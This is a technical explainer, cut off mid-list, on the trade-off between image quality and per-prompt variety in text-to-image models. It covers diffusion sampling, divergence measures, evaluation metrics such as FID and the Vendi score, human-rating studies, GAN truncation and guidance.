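# The Fidelity-Diversity Trade-off in Text-to-Image Generation: Why More Coherent Samples Tend to Be Less Varied

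## What the trade-off is and how image models sample

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce many different pictures, and most people look at several before they pick one. Developers and users can make each picture cleaner, more attractive or closer to the prompt, but most ways of doing this also make pictures from the same prompt look more alike. Researchers call this the fidelity-diversity (or quality-diversity) trade-off.

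Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, show the trade-off on FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a small model from Black Forest Labs. They generated several pictures from a prompt about corgis in space, each from different noise, then generated them again from the same noise while raising the guidance scale w, which controls how strongly the sampler exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. At w = 1, which means no exaggeration, the pictures differ widely in layout, light, pose and style. By w = 6.25, a recommended value for this model, every picture shows the corgis riding a bicycle in the same pose with a galaxy behind them, and little varies apart from the lighting and the design of the bicycle. People accept this loss of variety because moderate guidance often improves individual pictures and makes them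 match the prompt more closely. Very high values cause oversaturated colors and unnatural details.

The convergence is much slower for some prompts. In the same experiment, pictures of houses still showed different buildings and framing at w = 13. Metzer and colleagues sorted twenty prompts by how much coverage guidance removed, on both FLUX.2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5. Plain scenery lost the least variety, while the prompts that ended up repeating one composition were mostly odd combinations like "a hedgehog wearing a crown on a throne made of pizza".

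### From noise to picture

Most current image models are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, describes the diffusion method as a fixed process that gradually corrupts data with noise and a learned process that removes the noise step by step.

In training, the computer takes a real image $X$ and adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of strength $\sigma$, which gives $Z = X + \sigma\varepsilon$. A network, the denoiser, then has to estimate the clean image. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is:

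$$\hat{x}(z,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z]$$

This average also gives the score, the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy image rises fastest. The score equals $(\hat{x} - z)/\sigma^2$, so it points from the noisy image $z$ toward the denoiser's estimate $\hat{x}$.

Sampling runs as follows.

1. A seed, which is just a number, fixes a field of pure noise.
2. The denoiser estimates the clean image behind it.
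3. The sampler moves part of the way toward that estimate and lowers the noise level.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no noise remains.

Suppose an "image" has a single pixel, whose value in the real data is either −3 or 3 with equal chance. The denoiser is then $3\tanh(3z/\sigma^2)$, where $z$ is the noisy pixel value and $\sigma$ is the noise level. At noise level 10, a pixel at 5 gets the estimate 0.45, close to the midpoint of the two possible values. At noise level 1, a pixel at only 1 gets 2.99. The estimate therefore stays near the midpoint early in sampling and later moves close to whichever value has the same sign as the noisy pixel. As a result, different seeds end at different values, as they should.

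Real images also take shape from coarse to fine, though the early estimates leave less undecided. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), even the first estimate contains the global layout, the dominant colors and the placement of objects.

A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the denoiser takes as a second input. The average then runs only over images that fit the prompt. So the prompt narrows the range of possible pictures, and the seed determines which one comes out. Some samplers add no noise after the start, while others add fresh noise at each step, which the seed also determines. With an exact denoiser and small enough steps, the two types produce the same distribution of pictures. Most text-to-image models run this process in a compressed representation of the image, called the latent space, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels.

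Flow models, which include the FLUX family, learn a velocity $v$ that carries noise to an image along a path $x_t = tx + (1-t)\varepsilon$. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) converts this velocity into a denoiser, $x_t + (1-t)\,v(x_t,t)$, so the account above covers flow models too.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading approach before diffusion, turn a random vector into an image in a single pass. The generator is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. Token-based models represent an image as a set of discrete pieces, called tokens, much as text is made of words. Autoregressive models sample the tokens one after another, while masked models start with blank tokens and fill in several at a time. In both, the randomness comes from sampling the tokens instead of from an initial field of noise.

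### Fidelity, alignment and two kinds of diversity

Fidelity is how realistic, coherent and free of defects individual images are. Prompt alignment, which some papers call consistency, is how well an image shows what the prompt asks for. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) uses "fidelity" for both, as does much of the literature, but an image can easily have one without the other. For example, a flawless photograph of a cat has high fidelity but poor alignment with the prompt "a dog".

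Per-prompt diversity is how much images generated from the same prompt differ when only the seed changes. A common way to measure it, used in *Determinism of Randomness* (2025), is to generate several images per prompt, changing only the seed, then average the distance between all pairs, and finally average over prompts. Overall diversity is how much of the range of real images a model covers across many prompts. In this report, "diversity" alone means per-prompt diversity.

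A model can have high overall diversity but low per-prompt diversity. Suppose one model has a single picture for each animal, which it returns whatever the seed, and another has five equally likely pictures for each. If the first is prompted for 100 animals and the second for 10, the first can produce 100 distinct pictures and the second only 50, even though the first always returns the same picture when a prompt is repeated.

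Jalali and colleagues built a real case with DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image model. One set of pictures showed many breeds of dog and bird under similar prompts. The other showed the same dog and the same bird in different scenes, because the prompts asked for different scenes. Two standard diversity scores that ignore the prompts rated the second set higher. Their remedy splits the total variety of the images $X$ into a part that remains once the prompt $T$ is known and a part that the prompts account for:

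$$H(X) = H(X \mid T) + I(X;T)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the logarithm of the effective number of distinct outcomes, and $I$ is the information that images and prompts share. For the second animal model, with ten prompts and five pictures each, the equation becomes log 50 = log 5 + log 10, where only the log 5 comes from the model itself.

A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates its probability, such as one typical pose or composition. Mode collapse means the output covers only a few of the modes it should. The term comes from GANs, whose generators sometimes produced only a handful of images that the second network reliably classified as real. The corgis at w = 6.25 are a partial case because pose and setting have collapsed but the bicycle still varies.

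### Why the trade-off is not a logical necessity

A model that sampled from exactly the distribution of real images that go with a prompt would face no trade-off, because its images would look as real as real ones and vary as much. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes the general point that most training methods arrive at the same answer if the model can represent the true distribution and the data are unlimited. The methods give different answers only when the model cannot match the data.

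Actual models never match it exactly because their networks and training data are finite. The resulting error can show up as malformed pictures, as pictures the model fails to produce, or as some of each.

The second cause would remain even with a perfect model, because users often want something better, or more typical, than the average real image. Captioned images from the web include blurry snapshots and careless crops, and a perfect model would reproduce them as often as they occur. To give a user only the most striking tenth of images, a model has to leave out the rest of the distribution.

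Metzer and colleagues prove that any gain in alignment beyond plain conditional sampling (w = 1) requires moving at least a minimum distance from the model's own conditional distribution, and that each further gain requires a larger additional move than the last. No sampler or fine-tuned version of the model can avoid this limit. But an imperfect model's distribution differs from that of real images. If it includes deformed corgis, for example, moving away from it may bring the output closer to real photographs. The theorem therefore does not rule out methods that remove errors while keeping the variety found in real images.

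### Two peaks and one bell curve

Which way an imperfect model errs depends on how its training measures error. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. With $p$ for the real distribution and $q$ for the model's, they are

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

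The forward version grows without limit if the model gives almost no probability to something that occurs in the data, so minimizing it produces a mass-covering fit, which spreads over all the data. In the reverse version, anything the model never generates contributes exactly zero, but generating something that almost never occurs in the data is heavily penalized. Minimizing it therefore produces a mode-seeking fit.

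*Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024) uses a test case that is a softened version of the one-pixel image. The target has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model can only be a single bell curve. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) explains that the best forward fit matches the mean and variance of the whole distribution, while the best reverse fit matches only one peak. The table gives the values calculated from the definitions, with divergences in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

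| Fit | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Samples within 0.3 of a peak | Peaks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve: mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 2.7 | about 179 | about 10% | both |
| Narrow curve: mean 3, standard deviation 0.1 | about 899 | 0.69 | 99.7% | one |

The wide curve covers both peaks, but nine in ten of its samples land where there is almost no data. If these were images, they would be unusable. Nearly all samples from the narrow curve are good, but they miss half of the real distribution.

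The 0.69 in the table is log 2, which follows from a general rule. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, shows that when peaks do not overlap, a model that reproduces one peak perfectly and drops the rest has a reverse KL of $-\log \pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of the data in that peak. This penalty can be tiny. If 90% of corgi photographs show the dog standing, a model that never draws any other pose has a reverse KL of only 0.11 nats. *TMPO* (2026) slightly overstates the point by describing such collapse as free of penalty.

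Forward KL has the opposite weakness, since it may barely penalize a model for producing bad samples. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the average log-likelihood of the data, which Theis and colleagues show can be a poor measure of sample quality. Replacing 99% of a good model's samples with noise lowers its log-likelihood by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, whereas different models of 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands of nats. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but has a very low likelihood on new images.

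If the model has two bell curves instead of one, both divergences drop to zero at the same solution, and the conflict disappears. *Discrete Diffusion Playground* (2026) found a less extreme version of this with token-based models on a two-dimensional mixture whose true density is known. Autoregressive models beat masked ones on the KL measures, so the better models covered more of the distribution and also put less probability outside it. The masked models captured the main peaks but spread probability around their edges. Image distributions are far more complicated, and no one should expect a real model to reach zero.

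Ordinary diffusion training tends to be mass-covering. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows that the squared error of the score, averaged over noisy real data with a particular weighting of noise levels, equals the forward KL between the true denoising process and the learned one. Practical training often uses other weightings, so the equivalence is only loose, but it is consistent with the varied pictures at w = 1. Guidance instead concentrates probability around the dominant modes for a prompt and suppresses the rarer ones, according to the approximate description in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*.

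## How quality and variety are measured

Nobody knows the true distribution of real images, which is needed to calculate a KL divergence, so researchers work from samples. Some measures score a single image, some compare thousands of generated images with real ones, and some compare images generated from the same prompt with each other.

Most of these measures start from an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a trained network computes from an image. Similar images get similar lists. The network is often CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training brings the embedding of each image close to that of its caption. Closeness means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an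 image matches its prompt, is the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

### Scores for single images

The best-known measure of attractiveness is the LAION aesthetic predictor, named after the non-profit organization that released it. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, pieced together its history from code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted video. The predictor computes an image's CLIP embedding and feeds it to a small network, which scores the image's aesthetics from roughly 1 to 10. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, trained this network to reproduce people's average ratings of about 430,000 images. The predictor does not use the prompt, so its score does not measure alignment. LAION used the predictor to select the images on which Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers now also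 use it to evaluate generated images.

Preference scorers do take the prompt into account. Two popular ones, HPSv2 and PickScore, are versions of CLIP that their developers trained further on human choices between images made from the same prompt. If $s(x,t)$ is the score of image $x$ for prompt $t$, the probability that a person prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{s(x_1,t)}}{e^{s(x_1,t)} + e^{s(x_2,t)}}$$

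Before any rescaling of the published scores, an image that scores one unit higher than another should win 73% of the time. People choosing between two images consider both how each image looks and how well it fits the prompt, so these scores mix fidelity with alignment.

Researchers usually score a set of images by averaging the individual scores. Ten copies of a picture therefore score the same as the picture alone, and no set can have a higher average than copies of its best image. When one picture scores above the rest, choosing a setting by its average score, or training a model to raise that score, favors repetition.

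### Whose taste the scores reflect

About 60% of Schuhmann's training images are photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language contest site, with about 200 votes each. Another 34% are early AI-generated pictures with an average of only 1.2 ratings each. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of those ratings. The rest of the images come from a little-known collection that 18 LAION volunteers rated. Schuhmann chose the design and the mix of data largely by looking at the results and trusting his own taste.

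Taylor and colleagues also point out that members voted on how good a contest photograph was for a given theme, and that themes such as fear drew lower votes overall. Photographs that divided the voters were often unconventional, but the predictor learned only from the average vote. A picture that half the voters loved and half disliked therefore counted the same as one that everybody found ordinary.

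Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on art. Of 249,351 works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The predictor may give higher scores to flat, figurative pictures than to photographs of objects, which could explain part of this gap. Its scores also vary with the style of a painting. On WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art, 208 of 214 works by the French cityscape painter Edouard Cortès reached the threshold, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

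Scores also vary with the subject of a photograph. In LAION's collection of 1.2 billion images, captions that mention women were more common above the threshold than expected by chance, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. A developer who keeps only high-scoring images therefore removes poor pictures but also narrows the range of styles and subjects.

Preference scorers do little better at detecting whether a picture is true to an unfamiliar culture. For *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 300 dishes, garments, buildings and other cultural items, and hired three people from each country to rate generated images of that country's items. Among other things, the raters judged how likely they would be to find such an image in their country. The rank correlation between these ratings and the scores from HPSv2 and PickScore was between 0.18 and 0.24 for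 three image models, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Ratings from three people per country are noisy, but noise probably doesn't fully explain the weak correlation, because the same scores reached 0.33 to 0.45 when the raters judged how closely an image resembled real photographs of the item.

Rege and colleagues also warn that a scoring model may overrate a generator if the two models' training data overlap. Both can have learned the same wrong appearance for an item.

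The aesthetic predictor's scores match human ratings of general visual quality moderately well. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 168 generated images and found a correlation of 0.50 for the predictor's second version. The human raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.57.

### Comparing generated images with real ones

The Inception Score uses a classifier called Inception, which assigns an image to one of 1,000 categories. If $p(y|x)$ is the classifier's set of category probabilities for image $x$, and $p(y)$ is their average over all generated images, then

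$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

The Inception Score is high when an image classifier is confident about each image and the images are spread evenly over the classifier's 1,000 categories. It falls if a model omits categories, but a model that produces only one perfect picture for each category can still reach the maximum score of 1,000.

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares generated images with a reference set of real ones. It takes embeddings from the same network, fits a bell curve in many dimensions to each set, and measures the distance between the two curves. With means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images,

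$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, so a model whose images vary too little can get the same FID as one whose images vary too much.

Precision, recall, density and coverage are instead based on neighborhoods in embedding space. Each real image is surrounded by a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbor, and generated images inside such a ball count as realistic. The table shows these measures for the two bell curves from the earlier example, where the target has peaks at −3 and 3. The pixel value itself serves as the embedding. The values are approximate and assume large samples of equal size and $k = 5$.

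| Measure | Definition | Wide curve | Narrow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Distance between fitted bell curves | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| Precision | Share of generated images inside at least one real image's ball | 10–15% | 100% |
| Recall | Share of real images inside at least one generated image's ball | 100% | 50% |
| Density | Average number of real images' balls that contain a generated image, divided by $k$ | 0.1 | 1 |
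| Coverage | Share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image | 30% | 50% |

FID gives the wide curve an almost perfect score despite its many bad samples, because it compares only means and spreads, and those match. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions and rarely form two such clear peaks, but FID still does not detect any difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

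Precision and density do not register at all that the narrow curve misses one peak. Density can even exceed 1 when generated images gather where real ones are most crowded. Recall and coverage both drop to 50%. But recall gives the wide curve full marks, because balls around thinly scattered samples are large and take in all the real images nearby. Bad pictures can raise recall in the same way. Coverage avoids this by drawing balls only around real images. (Metzer and colleagues' coverage index for guidance is a separate measure.)

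These metrics provide little information about per-prompt diversity when researchers generate only one image for each caption in a dataset, as they usually do for FID. This test cannot detect whether a model produces the same image for a prompt regardless of the seed, so high recall or coverage is evidence only of overall diversity.

### Distances between images from one prompt

For $n$ images from one prompt, the average distance between all pairs is

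$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

The choice of distance $d$ determines which differences count. LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, passes two images through a classification network and compares the network's internal responses position by position at several layers. Its weights come from human judgments of which image patches look more alike. Because the comparison goes position by position, moving the same dog from left to right increases the distance. Changing the background also increases it, even if the user cares only about the dog. Rege and colleagues note that LPIPS can fail to capture the meaning of a picture and instead reflect layout, color and texture.

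CLIP distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two CLIP embeddings. It mainly reflects differences that captions describe, so it may change little when the framing shifts slightly. DINO distance is calculated the same way, but with embeddings from a network trained on images without captions, and it tends to capture more detail about how objects look. DreamSim combines embeddings from several networks, including CLIP and DINO, and its developers tuned it to match people's judgments of which of two images is more similar to a third. Results from different distances are not interchangeable, so a claim that images became "20% less diverse" means little unless it names the distance used.

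Whichever distance is used, the average also rises less and less as a set gains more kinds of picture. Suppose a large set contains $m$ equally common kinds, with distance 0 within a kind and 1 between kinds. The average distance is then $1 - 1/m$, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four, 0.875 for eight and about 0.94 for 16. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) criticizes average similarity partly for this reason.

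Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separate diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For corgi pictures, these might be the number of poses, how often each occurs, and how different the poses look. For each component, they built five datasets that differed only in that component, then checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Average pairwise distance was the most widely used measure, but several others beat it on all three components. A graph-based entropy did best overall. Each dataset had 10,000 items, either simulated points or texts, so the ranking may not hold for the handful of images that most studies generate per prompt.

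### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng borrowed their alternative from ecology. Ecologists describe a forest by its effective number of species, the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy. To do this for images without naming any species, put the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ into entry $K_{ij}$ of a matrix, with 1 for each image's similarity to itself. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which are never negative and always add up to 1, then

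$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all images are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. For the earlier example with $m$ kinds of picture, the score is $m$.

Take four images in which every pair has similarity 0.8. The largest eigenvalue of $K/4$ is $(1 + 3 \times 0.8)/4 = 0.85$, and the other three are $(1 - 0.8)/4 = 0.05$. The entropy is

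$$-0.85\log 0.85 - 3 \times 0.05\log 0.05 \approx 0.138 + 0.449 = 0.587$$

and the Vendi score is $e^{0.587} \approx 1.8$. Now take two pairs of identical images with nothing in common between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

The two sets have almost the same Vendi score, but they would look very different to a user. The first contains four slight variations on one picture, while the second contains two unrelated pictures, each appearing twice. Average pairwise distance, defined as one minus similarity, separates them much more clearly, at 0.2 for the first set and 0.67 for the second. Many small differences raise the Vendi score somewhat, which is appropriate only if the user would notice them.

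The Vendi score also depends on the encoder. If another encoder assigned a similarity of 0.5 to every pair in the first set, the same four images would score 2.9. Scores are therefore comparable only when the encoder and the number of images are the same.

Pooling images from different prompts inflates the score, as it did for the DALL·E 3 dogs and birds. Researchers can avoid this by scoring each prompt separately and averaging the results, which requires several images per prompt.

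Jalali and colleagues offer another way to measure variety in data with only one image per prompt. They multiply each image similarity by the similarity of the two prompts, compute the entropy of the resulting matrix, and subtract the entropy of the prompt similarities alone. Exponentiating the difference gives the Conditional Vendi score, which reflects how much images vary when their prompts are similar. With ordinary CLIP embeddings for both images and prompts, an accurate estimate involves a space of about 260,000 dimensions, so they keep only the largest eigenvalues. They also use a related score called RKE, which is 1 divided by the average squared similarity and takes less computation because it needs no eigenvalues. RKE gives about 1.4 and 2 for the two sets of four images, a wider gap than the Vendi score gives.

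### Variation that comes from errors

Diversity scores don't measure image quality. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* that a model could achieve high diversity by producing random noise, since no two noisy images are alike. Milder errors can also produce high diversity. When Rege and colleagues prompted DALL·E 3 for a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, the images were diverse but did not look like pottery.

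In VIF-Bench tasks, a model has to combine several reference images while following visual instructions, such as boxes for the layout, an arrow for the direction of light, or a picture of a pose. Two language models grade the result from 1 to 10 on six criteria. Oshima and colleagues chose 12 tasks and had Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 generate five images for each.

| Visual instructions | Nano Banana Pro: CLIP distance | LPIPS | Task score | GPT-Image-1.5: CLIP distance | LPIPS | Task score |
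|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.481 | 7.74 | 0.066 | 0.412 | 8.55 |
| 2 | 0.142 | 0.542 | 7.40 | 0.042 | 0.381 | 8.58 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.567 | 7.04 | 0.079 | 0.438 | 8.49 |
| 4 | 0.216 | 0.578 | 6.48 | 0.124 | 0.505 | 6.03 |

More instructions leave fewer acceptable pictures, so outputs that follow all of them should be more alike. But as instructions were added, Nano Banana Pro's images became nearly three times as far apart in CLIP distance, while their task score fell. Oshima and colleagues suggest that different attempts broke different instructions, so the extra variation may be instability. GPT-Image-1.5 fits this explanation too, because its diversity jumped at the same point as its task score collapsed. The evidence is thin, because each level had only three tasks, and the tasks differed between levels. Still, it shows that a rise in CLIP distance or LPIPS is not necessarily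 an improvement.

Errors that repeat from image to image have no such effect. In *FouRA*, Borse, Kadambi and colleagues (2024) studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that teach an existing model a new style. When they raised the strength of a painting-style adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.6 to 1, visible artifacts appeared. The average HPSv2 score fell from 27.2 to 22.3, and pairwise LPIPS fell from 0.436 to 0.383. The pictures became both worse and more alike, which Borse and colleagues attribute to the adapter copying a few of its training images. Low diversity therefore does not show that a model has gained quality in return.

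Rege and colleagues describe weighting the Vendi score by a preference score. The combined score penalizes varied but low-quality images, but it cannot show whether a change came from quality or variety, and it inherits the preference score's biases. Plotting quality and variety separately shows which one changed. The best compromises form a Pareto front, the set of settings at which neither measure can improve without the other getting worse.

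### Whether diversity scores match human judgment

Albuquerque and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people see the variety that the Vendi score measures. They began with a pilot in which they knew the right answers. They generated sets of images, such as roses in eight colors and eight kinds of red flower, and showed two sets side by side to raters, who could pick either set as more diverse, call them equal, or say they could not answer.

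| Question to the raters | Correct with 4 images per set | Correct with 8 images per set |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which is more diverse in a named attribute, such as color? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Same, after counting the different values in each set | not given | 77.9% |

The answer key for the first row judged diversity by color, which the raters had no way to know. A rater could reasonably call eight kinds of red flower diverse, so the low figures do not mean that people are bad at seeing variety. The result shows that whether a set of images is diverse has no definite answer until someone specifies an attribute, and LPIPS and the standard Vendi score do not specify one.

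The main study used 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and their color or chairs and their style. A language model proposed the pairs, and the researchers checked them. Five image models generated 20 pictures for each prompt: Google's Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and Flux 1.1 from Black Forest Labs. For every pair of models, raters compared sets of eight images, with five raters per comparison. Including the pilots, 20 people made 24,591 annotations. Raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

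With the best encoders, the set with the higher Vendi score was the one raters judged more diverse about 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, since Albuquerque and colleagues left out the comparisons that raters called equal. Agreement rose to about 80% in the quarter of cases where the raters' counts differed by more than four. The score was a poor indicator of ties, because a small difference between two Vendi scores was hardly more common when raters saw the sets as equally diverse than when they did not.

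Across all comparisons of models, the encoders did not differ significantly. On the easy cases, encoders that use only the image did best, including Inception, DINOv2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. The ViT also did best in the pilot, where Inception did poorly. Albuquerque and colleagues explain that image models usually lose variety by producing near-duplicates, which Inception embeddings detect well, but that these embeddings fail when the background changes and the animal stays the same.

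They also tried encoders that take a question along with the image, hoping to focus the score on the right attribute. Asking about the color of the apple gave no consistent advantage over asking where the Eiffel Tower is, so the encoders apparently made little use of the text. Giving both sets of images to a multimodal language model worked better. When the prompt specified which attribute to count, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than the human raters on the pilot sets of eight images.

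Agreement of 65% is weak for a single prompt, but errors partly cancel over many prompts. When Albuquerque and colleagues combined all 86 concepts, the Vendi score never reversed a significant difference that raters found between two models. The score is therefore more trustworthy for ranking models than for judging one prompt. The study did not test average pairwise LPIPS this way, and its prompts excluded people.

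The same paper reports, under the heading "Absence of a Diversity-Fidelity Trade-off", that Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 all had the same average alignment score, 0.959 out of 1, although raters found Imagen 3 more varied than Imagen 2.5. This shows that one model can be more varied than another without following prompts less well. But the score measures alignment, not fidelity, and was close to its maximum for all three models. The models also differ in training and design, so the comparison cannot show what a single model loses when a user turns up its quality.

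## Truncation and guidance: trading variety for quality with one setting

Developers have several ways to improve a model's image quality without retraining it. One of the simplest applies to BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. BigGAN takes one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories instead of a prompt, so for this and the other ImageNet models below, per-prompt diversity means variety within a category, such as different views of a cheeseburger.

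### Truncation in GANs

BigGAN's generator receives a category and a list of random numbers, 120 for images of 128 by 128 pixels. In training, each number comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The truncation trick changes only the sampling after training, when the sampler redraws any number further from 0 than a chosen threshold until it falls inside. Brock and colleagues illustrate four thresholds, and the other columns here are calculated from the bell curve.

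| Threshold | Share of numbers redrawn | Standard deviation after truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.28 |
| 0.04 | 97% | 0.02 |

As the threshold falls, individual pictures improve, and the pictures of each category converge on a single typical image.

Many large models could not handle truncated noise and produced saturated, distorted pictures. A list of 120 ordinary random numbers, treated as a vector, has a length of about 11. At a threshold of 0.5 the length is about 3, which the generator almost never encounters in training. Brock and colleagues therefore tried to make the generator smoother, so that unfamiliar inputs would also give good pictures. They added a small penalty to its training, a form of orthogonal regularization:

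$$R(W) = \beta\,\|W^\top W \odot (\mathbf{1}-I)\|_F^2$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of network weights, and the expression adds up the squared overlaps between its different filters. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, 60% of models tolerated truncation, compared with 16% without the penalty.

The scores for the 128-pixel model show what truncation gains and loses.

| Truncation setting | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
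|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 99 |
| Lowest FID | 7.7 | 127 |
| Same Inception Score as real validation images | 9.6 | 166 |
| Highest Inception Score | 25 | 206 |

The Inception Score keeps rising because the classifier becomes more confident and the score doesn't penalize repetition within a category. FID improves at first, as truncation removes poor pictures, then gets much worse as variety disappears. In the last row, the model has a higher Inception Score than the real validation photographs, so its pictures are easier to classify.

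Truncation does not always improve FID at first. BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of the model, had an FID of 5.7 without truncation, and none of the truncated settings that Brock and colleagues report for it was better. The Inception Score does not always keep rising as truncation gets stronger, either. On JFT-300M, a much larger collection of photographs with more varied categories, it usually peaked at a truncation value between 0.5 and 1, whereas on ImageNet it peaked near 0. Brock and colleagues suspect that the variety within JFT's labels partly explains this difference.

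StyleGAN, which NVIDIA introduced in the same year, has a related setting. A small network first converts the random numbers into a second vector $u$, and the generator builds the picture from $u$. The sampler then pulls $u$ toward its average $\bar{u}$:

$$u' = \bar{u} + \psi\,(u - \bar{u})$$

At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes. At $\psi = 0.7$ every vector moves 30% of the way to the average, and at $\psi = 0$ all seeds give essentially the same picture.

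### Why lowering the temperature blurs diffusion images

Autoregressive models have an equivalent setting called the temperature, $\tau$. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\tau = 0.5$, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%.

Lower temperatures can make pictures look more realistic. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared a diffusion model of the same name with OpenAI's original DALL·E, an autoregressive model. Raters found GLIDE's picture more realistic 91% of the time when DALL·E ran at temperature 1, and 84% of the time when DALL·E ran at 0.85.

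Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, tried two ways of lowering the sampling temperature $\tau$ in a diffusion model. One multiplied the fresh noise at each sampling step by $\tau$. The other divided the model's noise prediction by $\tau$, which amounts to scaling up the score. Neither helped much, since low temperatures reduced both precision and recall, and even $\tau = 0.98$ produced smooth, blurry images.

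A simple case shows why scaling the score causes blur. Suppose an image consists of independent components, from broad structure to fine texture, and each varies along a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Sharpening this distribution to a temperature of 0.98 should shrink the variation of every component by the same 1%. Now take a sampler that adds no fresh noise and starts at a noise level $\sigma_{\max}$ far above every $s$. If it multiplies the score by $k = 1/\tau$ throughout, each component ends with standard deviation

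$$s\left(\frac{s}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{k-1}$$

With $\sigma_{\max} = 100$ and $\tau = 0.98$, a broad component with $s = 10$ loses 5% of its strength, while a fine one with $s = 0.01$ loses 17%. Fine texture fades most, so the image looks blurry. The error arises because the sampler reapplies the scaling at every noise level.

Cutting the fresh noise probably causes blur in a similar way. The denoiser then receives an image with less noise than its noise-level input specifies, so it removes some real texture along with the noise.

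### Guidance with a classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol found a setting that did work. They trained a classifier on noisy images, so that it could estimate the probability $p(y|x)$ that a half-finished picture $x$ belongs to category $y$. The gradient of $\log p(y|x)$ is the direction in which to change the pixels to make the category more probable. Classifier guidance adds this gradient to every sampling step:

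1. The diffusion model proposes the next, slightly cleaner image as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
2. To favor category $y$, the sampler should multiply this curve by $p(y|x)$.
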